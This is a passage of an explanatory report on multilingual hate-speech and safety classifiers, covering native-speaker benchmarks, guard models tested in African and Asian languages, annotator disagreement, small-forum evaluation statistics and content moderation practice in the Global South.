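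Singapore's RabakBench required much less work from speakers. Chua and colleagues, from the government's technology agency and a local university, began with forum comments in Singlish, a creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They rewrote some comments as chatbot requests and used language models to generate more texts that existing classifiers were meant to mislabel. A human reviewer discarded any that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

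Six fluent speakers labelled 50 examples. The team compared their labels with those of six language models and used the votes of the three models that agreed with the speakers most to label all 1,341 texts. For the Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions, language professionals settled on 20 good translations per language, and GPT-4o mini translated the full set using those as examples.

RabakBench tested 13 classifiers. WildGuard, an open guard model, had an F1 of 0.79 in Singlish and 0.02 in Tamil. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored at least 0.79 in all four languages and averaged 0.82. But 76.6% of the texts are unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.87, higher than the average of any classifier tested. RabakBench is therefore good at exposing missed harm, as in Tamil, but its average F1 is a poor measure of false alarms over phrases like the one about the metro tracks.

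*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), from another Southeast Asian team, objects that RabakBench's forum material mostly resembles people talking to each other rather than to a chatbot. The new benchmark covers seven languages, and native speakers wrote or checked every item.

Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, worked with people who receive online abuse. Its browser tool, Uli, hides abusive posts from its user. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how activists and researchers on gender and minority rights helped to define abuse, listed slurs and labelled about 7,700 tweets in each of three languages: Hindi, Tamil and Indian English.

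In interviews, the activists were not worried that the tool would hide too much, and some wanted it to catch posts that platforms allow. That is reasonable for a filter that only affects what its user sees. But if a platform trained a classifier on the same labels and used it to remove posts for everyone, it would take down many posts that its rules allow.

### When annotators disagree

During training, Uli's annotators often disagreed because the tweets came without context and each annotator imagined a different one. The team then split its question about gendered abuse in two. Annotators judged whether a tweet would be abusive if it were aimed at a woman or another person of marginalised gender, and whether it would be abusive if it were not aimed at such a person. For 26% of the tweets, at least one annotator gave different answers to the two questions. A classifier given only the text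 cannot determine which answer applies.

Annotators still agreed only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.26 and 0.49 for the two questions. For a simpler question, whether the tweet contained explicit or aggressive language, it was 0.35 in English, 0.50 in Hindi and 0.72 in Tamil. Arora and colleagues can't tell whether the differences between languages came from the annotators, the tweets or how annotators interpreted the guidelines.

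Some of this disagreement reflects real differences in experience, as it did among the seven experts who labelled posts about the Tigray war. A majority vote discards those differences. Tattle and the AfriHate team published each annotator's labels, so developers can see which posts annotators disagreed on. A platform could send such posts to a reviewer instead of letting a classifier decide.

Consistent labels seem to help classifiers. Mustafa and Wu cite a set of hate speech competitions in four languages. The best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English, although Bodo had the fewest resources of the four. Annotators had agreed much more often in Bodo (a kappa of 0.63, against 0.37 in English). But the Bodo posts were also easier, so the result does not show that a Bodo classifier would do better on real posts.

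Some labels are doubtful. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) tested five safety classifiers on four datasets covering 18 languages. One was MultiJail, the translated set that researchers used to compare chatbots across languages. All its prompts are labeled harmful, but Vajjala found questions such as "Who are the people getting married?" and "Why did you hit me?" among them. A classifier that correctly called these harmless would be scored as wrong in every language.

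The datasets and classifiers also covered different categories of harm. Google's ShieldGemma covers four kinds and MultiJail covers 18, so some of ShieldGemma's misses reflect a narrower definition of harm rather than poor detection. Vajjala checked the prompts only briefly and did not count how many were doubtful. Bad labels can't explain all the misses either, since one version of IBM's Granite Guardian classified a question about burning down an orphanage as harmful in English but safe in five other languages.

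In Vajjala's tests, average scores were highest on the one dataset that people had written separately in each language, which counts against the idea that native text exposes failures that translations hide. But the prompts differed between datasets, and those written by speakers may have been more explicit. Mustafa and Wu describe a case that supports the idea, in which ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 53% of the time on a Chinese test built around local values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler Chinese tests. That test was also deliberately adversarial, so local content may explain only part of the difference.

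### How many tests speakers have written

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Twenty-seven test safety, and only seven of those focus on low-resource languages. The remaining ten benchmarks test general abilities such as reasoning, and nine of those focus on low-resource languages. Researchers can therefore collect native data in these languages, but they have done so less often for safety.

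Only eight of the 37 consist entirely of native text. Two are translated entirely from English, two are synthetic, and the remaining 25 mix sources. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 make no real allowance for features of everyday language such as dialect and code-switching.

The reviewers scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features, including native data, community involvement and reporting by language. RabakBench came joint first with 14 points out of 18, and AfriHate had 13. To check the scores, Wu rated 12 of the benchmarks without seeing Mustafa's ratings. The two gave the same score 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time. The 92% is less impressive than it seems, because two people choosing at random from 0, 1 and 2 would be within one point 78% of the time and would match exactly 33% of the time.

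A one-point lead for RabakBench therefore means very little. The reviewers' agreement was especially low on whether data was native, with a kappa of 0.21, and the eight benchmarks counted as fully native are those that received the top score on this feature. The reviewers later tightened the definition and applied it to all 37 benchmarks, but they did not measure agreement again. The exact count is much less reliable than the broad finding that translated or mixed data is far more common than purely native data.

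### Exposure, pay and control

The people who know the slurs best have often been targets of them. In Tattle's focus groups, fatigue was the most prominent reaction to online hatred (Arora and Prabhakar, 2024, *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*). Labelling thousands of abusive tweets adds to annotators' exposure. Annotators for both Tattle and AfriHate could stop at any time, and 16 of Tattle's original 20 stayed to the end.

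Some Ugandan participants in the Amplify pilot feared repercussions if they wrote queries about sexual orientation. If speakers avoid a subject for their own safety, the dataset will lack examples on a subject where people may most need protection.

Suitable annotators are also expensive or busy. Muhammad and colleagues paid more than the minimum wage. Another project in Mustafa and Wu's review paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. The Amplify team had trouble recruiting experienced professionals and turned to younger ones, whose queries were slightly worse. Paying annotators can be a legal problem in some countries, including Brazil, so the team is considering offering certificates and authorship instead.

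Tattle credits all its annotators as co-authors except one who asked to remain anonymous. It released the data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone, including companies, reuse it with credit. Muhammad and colleagues ask that nobody use models built on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers review the decisions, but they have little power to enforce this once the data is public. Speakers can therefore be credited and paid for their work but still have little control over what others build from it.

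The data also goes out of date. AfriHate stops in 2023, and Twitter has since ended the free access that researchers used to collect it. New slurs can appear within months, as they did during the Tigray war, and someone has to find and label them even if retraining is fast. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier for Singapore's government that can be retrained in under two minutes, and tests it on comments split by date.

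Publishing those terms may help the people who use them, because they can see which code words researchers have noticed and switch to others. Newcomers can also learn the vocabulary from a public list. The AfriHate team published its lists anyway, which lets small groups build filters without repeating the work. Chua and colleagues released a public portion of RabakBench but planned to vet researchers before giving them fuller access. Vetting makes most sense for test items, because volunteer moderators need to see the term lists.

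### Local examples against translated ones

Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of translated and native-language training data in *Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (2024). They tuned the same model on either 24,616 comments translated from English or 3,000 Ukrainian tweets labelled by crowd workers, then tested both versions on three kinds of text.

| Training data | F1 on translated comments | F1 on Ukrainian texts sorted by keyword | F1 on crowd-labelled tweets |
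|---|---|---|---|
| 24,616 translated comments | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 3,000 Ukrainian tweets | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

On Ukrainian text, the model trained on local examples scored much higher than the model trained on translations, although it had an eighth as much training data. This margin probably overstates the advantage local examples would have for detecting hate speech, because the researchers defined toxicity as obscene language, which a model can learn largely as a list of words, and because the training tweets came from the same collection as much of the Ukrainian test material. On translated comments, the model trained on translations scored higher, so a team that tested only on translations would think it was the better choice.

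LionGuard 2 also found an advantage for local data, across a broader range of harms. Tan and colleagues' version trained on Singaporean comments averaged an F1 of 80.3%, compared with 45.3% for one trained on public English datasets and 81.5% for one trained on both. The final training set had about 20,000 local comments and fewer than 4,000 English texts, so the amount of data may explain some of the difference. The team also tried adding Malay and Tamil translations of the local comments, but dropped them because they lowered the scores. They suspect that the model used for translation either toned down the abuse or missed the context.

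*From One to Many* (2024) reports that translated examples worked better than native ones for making language models produce less toxic text in high-resource languages. With one method, toxicity fell by 44% using translated data and 38% using native data. The researchers measured toxicity with Google's Perspective, which was trained partly on translated English, and they suggest that this gave the translated data an advantage.

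None of these experiments compares a few hundred local examples with thousands of translated ones. The smallest local training set, in Ukrainian, had 3,000 examples. Small sets have proved useful for other jobs. In Singapore, 50 labelled examples were enough to choose which language models should label the rest. Native speakers also wrote 391 difficult cases to compare LionGuard 2 with five competitors. LionGuard 2 led by 8.3 points in Malay and 2.4 in Chinese, though with so few cases in each language, the Chinese lead could easily be chance. The test also confirmed that LionGuard 2 was still weak in Tamil.

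## Multilingual guard models and rules written by small communities, 2024 to 2026

AfriHate and LionGuard 2 labelled thousands of posts and trained classifiers, but most communities can't do either. They can use a guard model that somebody else has trained, and since 2024 developers have built such guards in two ways. Some translate a large English safety dataset and train one model on many languages at once. Others train a model to apply whatever written rules it is given with the text, so a community can supply its own.

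### One guard for many languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, a 2024 collection of English prompts and chatbot answers. The rest come from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers used language models to label the English originals and copied each label to the translations.

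Three people judged 50 examples per language to check this shortcut. Their majority verdicts on the original and the translation nearly always matched, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94. The three people agreed much less among themselves, with an alpha of 0.46. Translation therefore added little error to labels that were already uncertain in English.

On a test translated from the same English collection, the main PolyGuard model scored an F1 of 87.1% on harmful prompts, compared with 68.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. On XSafety, which has a different source, PolyGuard scored 72.1% in English and 35.3% in the other languages. Kumar and colleagues suggest that XSafety's short prompts hurt their model's score, but the English prompts are short too, so length can't explain the gap between English and the other languages. PolyGuard's 17 languages include Czech, Hindi and Thai but none from sub-Saharan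 Africa.

In NVIDIA's *CultureGuard* project, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tried to add the local content that translated datasets lack, without employing any speakers. One language model picked out the English examples tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for the target culture. For India, a request for jokes about Jews might become one for jokes about Sikhs. Google's software then translated the results. A program translated each text back into English and kept the translation only if an English guard gave the back-translated version the same verdict as the original.

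The finished dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages. Cultural rewriting raised the average F1 over eight tests from 81.7% to 82.8%, and additional jailbreak examples and filtering raised it to 84.2%. The small gain from rewriting is not surprising, because Joshi and colleagues found that some rewrites changed little or nothing, and the method can only replace one familiar target with another. The rewriting also happens in English, so it adds no insults from the target language, and the last check favours harm that an English classifier can recognise.

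The researchers report that their guard works about as well in languages it was not trained on, so they count more than 20 languages as supported. The extra languages they tested include Italian, Korean, Czech and Finnish. These all have plenty of digital text, so the result is little evidence of how well the guard works in Tigrinya or Twi, which have much less.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes guards that support 119 languages and dialects, trained on 1.19 million examples. But 13 languages account for 94% of those examples, and the team translated its material into only 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, the guards probably had little or no safety training data and rely on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining.

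Qwen3Guard labels a text safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label covers texts on which reasonable policies differ, and developers choose whether to treat them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The choice matters much more outside the major languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, switching the largest guard from strict to loose lowers its F1 from 92.1% to 74.8% in English, and from 83.9% to 43.9% on average across a group of 30 mostly smaller languages. The guard seems to label far more toxic text controversial in languages it handles less well. A developer who chose loose mode after testing in English could miss most toxic prompts in other languages.

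### A rule supplied with the text

All three of these guards have a fixed list of harms, which their developers chose. A community with different rules needs a guard that takes a run-time policy, a written rule given to the classifier together with the text. An ordinary guard estimates P(unsafe | text), while a guard with a run-time policy estimates

P(violation | policy, text)

This revives the idea behind the entailment method in Meta's Few-Shot Learner, but replaces the sentence "This is hate speech" with a whole policy. That method paired every example with the same sentence, so the tuned models could work largely without using the sentence's meaning.

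Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) varied the rules in the training data for *DynaGuard*, which made them much harder for the model to ignore. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies. For each policy, a language model generated a conversation in which a chatbot either followed the rules or broke at least one. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general language models judge single rules most reliably. DynaGuard learned from these labels to check a whole policy at once.

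On 543 handcrafted examples whose rules had not appeared in training, DynaGuard's F1 was 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. Another experiment separated the ability to follow rules from knowledge of common harms. Training a small Qwen model on ordinary safety data raised its F1 on the new rules from 26.7% to only 33.3%, but training it on DynaGuard's training policies raised it to 75.4%. Many of these policies concern business matters, such as not offering discounts, and all of the data is in English, so the experiment doesn't show how well the guard would apply a forum's rule about ethnic insults in Hausa.

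In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models for the same purpose, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the models reason step by step from the policy before labelling the content. In the setup described in Mozilla.ai's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer puts the policy in the system message, and the model ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The developer can change a rule by editing the policy.

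Run-time policies have not removed the need for labelled data. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI's larger open-weight safety model was 46.3% accurate on an internal test with several policies, and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate. OpenAI also acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a newer family of guards that try to identify every rule an AI agent has broken. Identifying every broken rule would also help a moderator explain a removal.

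### Fifteen models in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of guard in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. It started with English queries that African professionals had written for the Amplify Initiative. One query is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks.

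For each query, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country and subject. Two other language models wrote conversations of three to five turns, one in which the chatbot followed the policy and one in which it broke a rule. Google Translate then translated the policies and conversations. The researchers compared three settings: everything in English, the conversation in an African language with the policy in English, and both in the African language.

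| Model | F1, all English | F1, local conversation, English policy | F1, both local |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guards with fixed categories** | | | |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| **Guards with run-time policies** | | | |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
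| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| **General models** | | | |
| Qwen 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Each query produced one compliant and one violating conversation, so about half of the conversations are violations. A program that labeled every conversation a violation would have an F1 of about 67. With both texts in the local language, six of the 15 models scored below that, and CultureGuard only matched it.

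The fixed-category guards check for their own list of harms, but the test measures whether they can detect that a chatbot broke a particular policy, perhaps by leaving out advice the policy required. This mismatch probably explains much of Llama Guard 3's low score of 50.2 in English. Its further fall to 37.6 is better evidence of a language problem.

The general models scored from 94 to 99 on the English test. They all did worse in African languages, though by widely varying amounts. Across selected models, the error rate with English policies was 19% in Swahili and 41% in Ewe. With local policies, it reached 44% in Nyanja and 42% in Luganda, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

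#### The 120B model and the effect of size

gpt-oss-safeguard 120B scored 52.0 with local policies, 26 points below the version a sixth of its size. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that intensive safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the general gpt-oss 120B, which lacks this training, also did much worse than its 20B counterpart (64.6 against 75.4).

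The larger safeguard model scored 81.5 on local conversations when the policy was in English. It evidently understood much of the conversations, so the translated policies must have caused the trouble. The model may have misread them, or it may have stopped giving verdicts in the format the scoring program required.

The results only partly support the researchers' description of size as a "multilingual safety buffer". DeepSeek, by far the largest model, had the best score with local policies. The larger model did better within the Qwen and Llama families, though by only 1.6 points for Qwen. In the gpt-oss family the larger model did worse, and gpt-oss-safeguard 20B came within 2.3 points of DeepSeek with about 3% as many parameters. A community choosing a model would learn more from a small test in its own language than from the number of parameters.

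#### Machine-translated policies

Eight of the ten models that could apply a written policy did better when it was in English. The policies in other languages were machine translations, often poor ones, so this result does not establish that communities should write their rules in English. On an automatic quality score out of 100, the translated conversations averaged 92 or more in all ten languages, but the policies averaged 54 in Yoruba, 49 in Nyanja and 43 in Igbo. A speaker of the language could write a much clearer policy, and the experiment does not show how the models would do with it.

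Abdullahi and colleagues kept a test item only if both its policy and its conversation scored above 70. They chose this cut-off after four native speakers of Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa each checked 20 items. The filter reduced Igbo from 388 test items to 98 and Nyanja from 144 to 39. The remaining items are those that Google Translate handled best, so the results probably overstate how well the models perform in those languages.

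The researchers had planned to include Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, as the eleventh language. Its 261 translated conversations averaged 0.38 for quality and its translated policies scored zero, so they removed it. Excluding unusable translations was reasonable, but it left the language with the worst technology out of the averages. A benchmark that depends on machine translation can't measure safety in a language that the translation software does not handle.

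The quality score has its own weakness, because a language model produces it. Ewe had some of the highest scores for both policies and conversations, but also the highest error rate with English policies. The translations may be good and the guards may process Ewe poorly. But no Ewe speaker checked the translations, and a language model that processes Ewe poorly may also give bad translations high scores.

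*UbuntuGuard* tests whether guards can apply culturally specific rules in African languages, which is an important step. However, GPT-5 wrote the rules, based on local experts' concerns, so the paper does not test rules that the communities wrote.

### Small classifiers for Singapore and Bangla

A local team with some technical skill can train its own small classifier instead. A government team built LionGuard 2 with 26,207 texts. Three language models labelled each text, and the team kept only those that all three labelled the same way.

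LionGuard 2 takes little compute to train because it relies on OpenAI's embedding model, which turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The team trains only a small 3.2-megabyte network that takes this vector as input. In a pilot experiment, Tan and colleagues compared this approach with fine-tuning Llama Guard 3.

| | Embeddings and small network | Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
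| Training time | 60 seconds on an ordinary processor | 16 hours on a data-centre graphics chip |
| F1 on the team's own test | 82.9 | 82.1 |
| F1 on RabakBench, Singlish | 85.8 | 89.8 |

The final version scored 88.1 in Singlish and 66.6 in Tamil on RabakBench. The paper gives scores of 87.8 for Chinese and 78.4 for Malay in one place but swaps them in another. Flagging every text would score only about a point below the best of these results, so even the best result doesn't show that false alarms are rare.

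The Singlish score depended heavily on the embedding model, and was between 45 and 61 with three open alternatives. The classifier therefore relies on a commercial service to process every text, and the team may have to retrain it whenever OpenAI changes the model.

The training set contained hardly any Tamil, so the Tamil score came almost entirely from cross-lingual transfer. A version trained only on machine-translated Tamil scored 21.2, while the final version scored 66.5.

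Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, trained a guard on far less data (1,664 prompts) and used no large model. The guard screens chatbot prompts in six forms of Bangla (Bengali): the standard script, Latin letters, two kinds of mixture with English, careless spelling and regional dialect. It counts runs of three to six characters as well as whole words, so it can partly recognise a misspelt word from its fragments. The paper does not give a cost, but an ordinary computer can train this kind of model.

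The guard blocks a prompt if the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.43. It also holds a prompt for clarification if none of its three categories (safe, harmless but sensitive, and unsafe) has a probability above 0.55. On 354 test prompts, it caught 88.5% of the harmful ones, compared with 55.2% for a small Qwen3Guard and 41.7% for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. It wrongly flagged 20.0% of harmless prompts, more than Qwen3Guard (13.3%) but fewer than Nemotron (35.6%).

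BanglaVeilGuard had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same sources and went through the same spelling rules. Four of the six forms are rule-based variations on standard Bangla, so they are more regular than what people really write. Even so, this simple classifier caught many prompts that two much larger guards missed.

When Hassan and Hossain used the guard to screen prompts to chatbots, it blocked about 40% of harmless prompts overall and up to 73% of those in dialect. The guard appeared to flag harmless writing as dangerous because it was unfamiliar.

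The published percentages and confidence intervals imply that most of the chatbot tests used only 16 harmful and 15 harmless prompts in each form, although the paper reports using all 354. The 73% would then be 11 prompts out of 15. Claude Opus 4.8's reported failure rate of 93.8% without the guard is also doubtful. The scoring program looked for set refusal phrases, and many of Claude's answers reached a 128-token limit, which may have cut off the refusal.

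### Communities that run their own servers

LionGuard 2 is deployed on a platform that screens text for Singapore's government services. A technology agency with its own machine-learning staff operates the platform. Tan and colleagues were still planning continuous monitoring when they published, so their scores come from tests rather than daily use.

Tools for volunteers are also in development. Discord, where many communities run their own servers, gave OpenAI early feedback on gpt-oss-safeguard, according to TechInformed. So did ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up with $27 million. Maginative reported that ROOST plans to share moderation consoles, policy templates and test datasets with smaller platforms. This is evidence of interest from real communities, but not of how many harmful posts the models catch on their servers.

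A community can measure that itself on a small scale. Suppose volunteers run a Burmese-language forum with 1,000 posts a day, of which about ten break the rules. They have no machine-learning staff but are willing to label 100 posts.

#### Writing the policy

Small communities could begin with five to eight short rules that include exceptions and local meanings. One might read: "Remove posts that use *kalar* to insult people. Allow the names of foods and household objects that contain the word, and allow posts that quote it to criticise it." A rule like this takes a speaker of the language a few minutes to write, and it adds knowledge to the policy that the model may lack.

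Two volunteers should then label the same posts separately. Where they disagree, the rule may be unclear, and they can rewrite it before testing any model. *DynaGuard*'s labelling method suggests asking the model about one rule at a time, though checking eight rules then takes eight runs per post. *UbuntuGuard*'s results suggest trying the policy in both English and Burmese.

The forum could run gpt-oss-safeguard 20B on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The larger model needs an H100, a data-centre chip, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The forum could also translate the posts and use an English classifier, if the translation keeps the insults. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which this approach worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

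#### Setting a threshold

gpt-oss-safeguard returns a verdict, so the volunteers can make it stricter or more lenient only by changing the policy. A classifier such as LionGuard 2 returns a score, and they can choose the threshold to suit their time. If they can read 50 posts a day, they run the classifier on last week's posts and find the score that 5% of them exceed. This step needs no labels.

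#### Measuring the errors

The 100 labelled posts are more useful as a test than as training data, since tuning on so few often achieves little. If the volunteers sampled posts at random, they would have to read about 2,000 to find 20 harmful ones. They can instead take 20 from their record of past removals and add 80 harmless posts chosen at random, but the test will then miss any kind of abuse that nobody noticed before.

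Suppose the classifier catches 16 of the 20 harmful posts, a recall of 80%. The Wilson interval, which Hassan and Hossain also use, gives the range of true rates compatible with such a result. For a measured rate p among n posts, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Labelled posts | Flagged | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful | 10 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
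| 20 harmful | 16 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 harmful | 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 200 harmful | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 80 harmless | 4 | 5% | 2% to 12% |

If the classifier catches 16 of 20 harmful posts, its true miss rate could be anywhere from one in 12 to two in five. Even if it catches all 20, it could still miss up to 16% of harmful posts in use. The uncertainty is greater if several of the posts come from one user or one quarrel, because related posts provide less information than unrelated ones.

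Twenty posts are also too few to choose between similar models. Suppose one classifier catches 13 of the posts, and another catches those 13 and three more. The second may be no better, because when two equally good classifiers differ on three posts, one of them will catch all three a quarter of the time. The test can still expose a very bad model, since a classifier that catches only two of the 20 almost certainly has a true recall below one third.

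Precision is 80% here, but the large share of harmful posts inflates it, as in other test sets. On a normal day, with ten harmful posts among 1,000, the same classifier would catch eight of them and flag about 50 of the 990 harmless posts, so only 14% of flagged posts would be harmful. Given the interval for false positives, it could flag from about 20 to 120 harmless posts a day. Automatic removal would be a mistake at these rates, but reviewing a queue of about 60 posts may suit a few volunteers better than reading all 1,000.

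If the volunteers rewrite the policy to fix errors on the 100 posts, they need new posts to measure the result. Random checks of unflagged posts are of limited help, because finding nothing harmful in 300 of them shows only that fewer than about 1% are harmful, and only 1% of all posts on this forum are harmful. Posts that the classifier flagged can't be used to estimate recall either, since it has already caught them. To collect 200 harmful posts and get a usefully narrow interval, the forum would have to rely on other sources, mainly reports from its members.

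## Who runs the classifiers: platforms, reviewers and disclosure since 2023

On a small forum, the same few volunteers write the rules, set the threshold, read the flagged posts and answer complaints. On a large platform these jobs belong to different teams, often in different companies and countries, and a weakness in any of them can cancel out a better model. If reviewers check flagged posts before removal, then roughly

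share of hateful posts removed = recall × share of flagged posts reviewed × share of hateful posts that reviewers recognise

In the worked example at the start, the classifier for language A catches 80% of hateful posts and flags 13,950 posts in all. Ten reviewers who each read 700 flagged posts, in random order, get through half of them. If they don't know the dialect well and recognise only 70% of the hateful posts they read, the platform removes 28% of all hateful posts. Raising the classifier's recall to 90% would increase this to about 31%, while hiring ten more reviewers would double it to 56%.

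### Four languages and the people who review them

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) studied content moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua over 18 months. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four case studies. The researchers interviewed moderators, creators, activists and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The Kiswahili study (CDT, 2024) used 143 survey responses and 23 interviews. The other sample sizes in the table can be calculated from the published percentages.

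| Language | Countries | Respondents | Reported a removal or restriction | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 161 | 42% | 77% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 111 | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 22% | 76% |

Some of the removals were probably correct, so these figures are not error rates. Kiswahili speakers often said their posts were removed because they broke the rules, while two-thirds of the affected Tamil speakers thought the platform wanted to silence their opinion. Most respondents in every language worried about hate speech, and many had also had posts removed, so a stricter or more lenient threshold would satisfy only some of them.

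Meta, X and YouTube apply nearly the same rules everywhere. Company staff told the researchers that uniform rules are easier to apply at scale and harder for governments to influence. But such rules miss harms their writers did not foresee. Tamil users said platforms left caste-based harassment up because the rules did not mention caste. Quechua moderators worked from rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. They said some harmful posts stayed up because the words in them had no Spanish equivalent.

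TikTok adapts some rules to each region. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf, but allow the same video from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a stimulant plant, but Tanzanians could not. This approach respects local custom but disadvantages people who challenge it. Moderators also often forgot which interpretation applied where. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with three million users, assigns moderators to content from their own country and relies mainly on human review. Elswah and colleagues found JamiiForums' approach promising but doubted that it would work on a much larger platform.

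The big platforms outsource much of their content review, mainly to Teleperformance, Majorel (which Teleperformance later acquired), Sama and Concentrix. Moderators described two weeks of training, an easy dialect test and a workload of 700 to 1,000 items a day, or 29 to 41 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift.

These companies matched moderators to languages only loosely. Tunisians reviewed posts from the Gulf, and Kenyans handled most Kiswahili content, including Tanzania's, because hiring locally avoided visa problems. Some moderators received Tamil posts machine-translated into English, without knowing what the original language was. A representative of one platform said it sometimes translated Quechua into Spanish for review. Because translation can remove an insult, human review adds much less in these cases than it seems to. Reviewers' mistakes can also end up in training data,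 as in the *ta-yote* case.

### Disguised spellings and mass reports

Many users responded to removals they considered wrong by changing how they wrote. Maghrebi users replaced letters with numbers, left the dots off Arabic letters or posted a watermelon emoji to mean Palestine. Tamil users put spaces or asterisks inside words and blurred political symbols. Some Quechua speakers wrote in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove a post in Spanish, because they had found that platforms often didn't moderate Quechua.

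A filter that wrongly removes political posts gives ordinary users a reason to disguise their spelling. Classifiers handle disguised spellings badly because these are rare in training data, and abusive users can copy them.

Other users turned to civil society groups, which forward complaints to contacts inside the companies. This route works only while the contacts keep their jobs, and platforms have laid off many trust and safety staff. Users in the Maghreb and East Africa also organised mass reports to get abuse removed when single reports had failed.

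Mass reporting can also silence people. In *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026), the Ethiopian organisation Inform Africa describes a "mass reporting crisis" on TikTok that affected the country's most-followed creator, who has 5.4 million followers. A former moderator's account helps explain why this works. Bereket Tsegay, who speaks Amharic, reviewed African videos for TikTok in Kenya, including many in languages he did not understand, such as Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it. If many people had reported it, he took it down. The Christian Science Monitor published his account in March 2026, and Chamisa (2026) retells it in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*. This is one man's experience, but it shows how the number of reports can decide a case when the reviewer can't understand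 the language.

### Is a shortage of data the main cause?

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 experts who build language tools or detect harmful content, most of them in the same four languages. Twelve worked in academia and four on trust and safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The paper argues that data scarcity is only part of the problem and that the companies make it worse.

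One complaint was about access to posts. Meta, X and Reddit have blocked the scraping tools that researchers used to collect them, and TikTok offered its research interface only to people in the United States and Europe. A Swahili specialist in Tanzania said people used the word *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite violence around Kenya's 2007 election, but by 2022 were using phrases from a popular song. The specialist could not get the old or new posts to study the change.

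The interviewees also blamed company priorities. A former Meta employee said that the trust and safety team had put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. Small firms reported that large companies wanted their tools and datasets only for free. A Quechua linguist who approached Google said the company proposed that her group work as volunteers.

A third complaint was that the software was designed around English. Some systems use stemming, which reduces words to a root before classifying them. In Tamil, one root can produce thousands of words. A stemmer turned a Tamil word for "nipples", which is common in sexual harassment, into one for "sprout", and the classifier missed the abuse.

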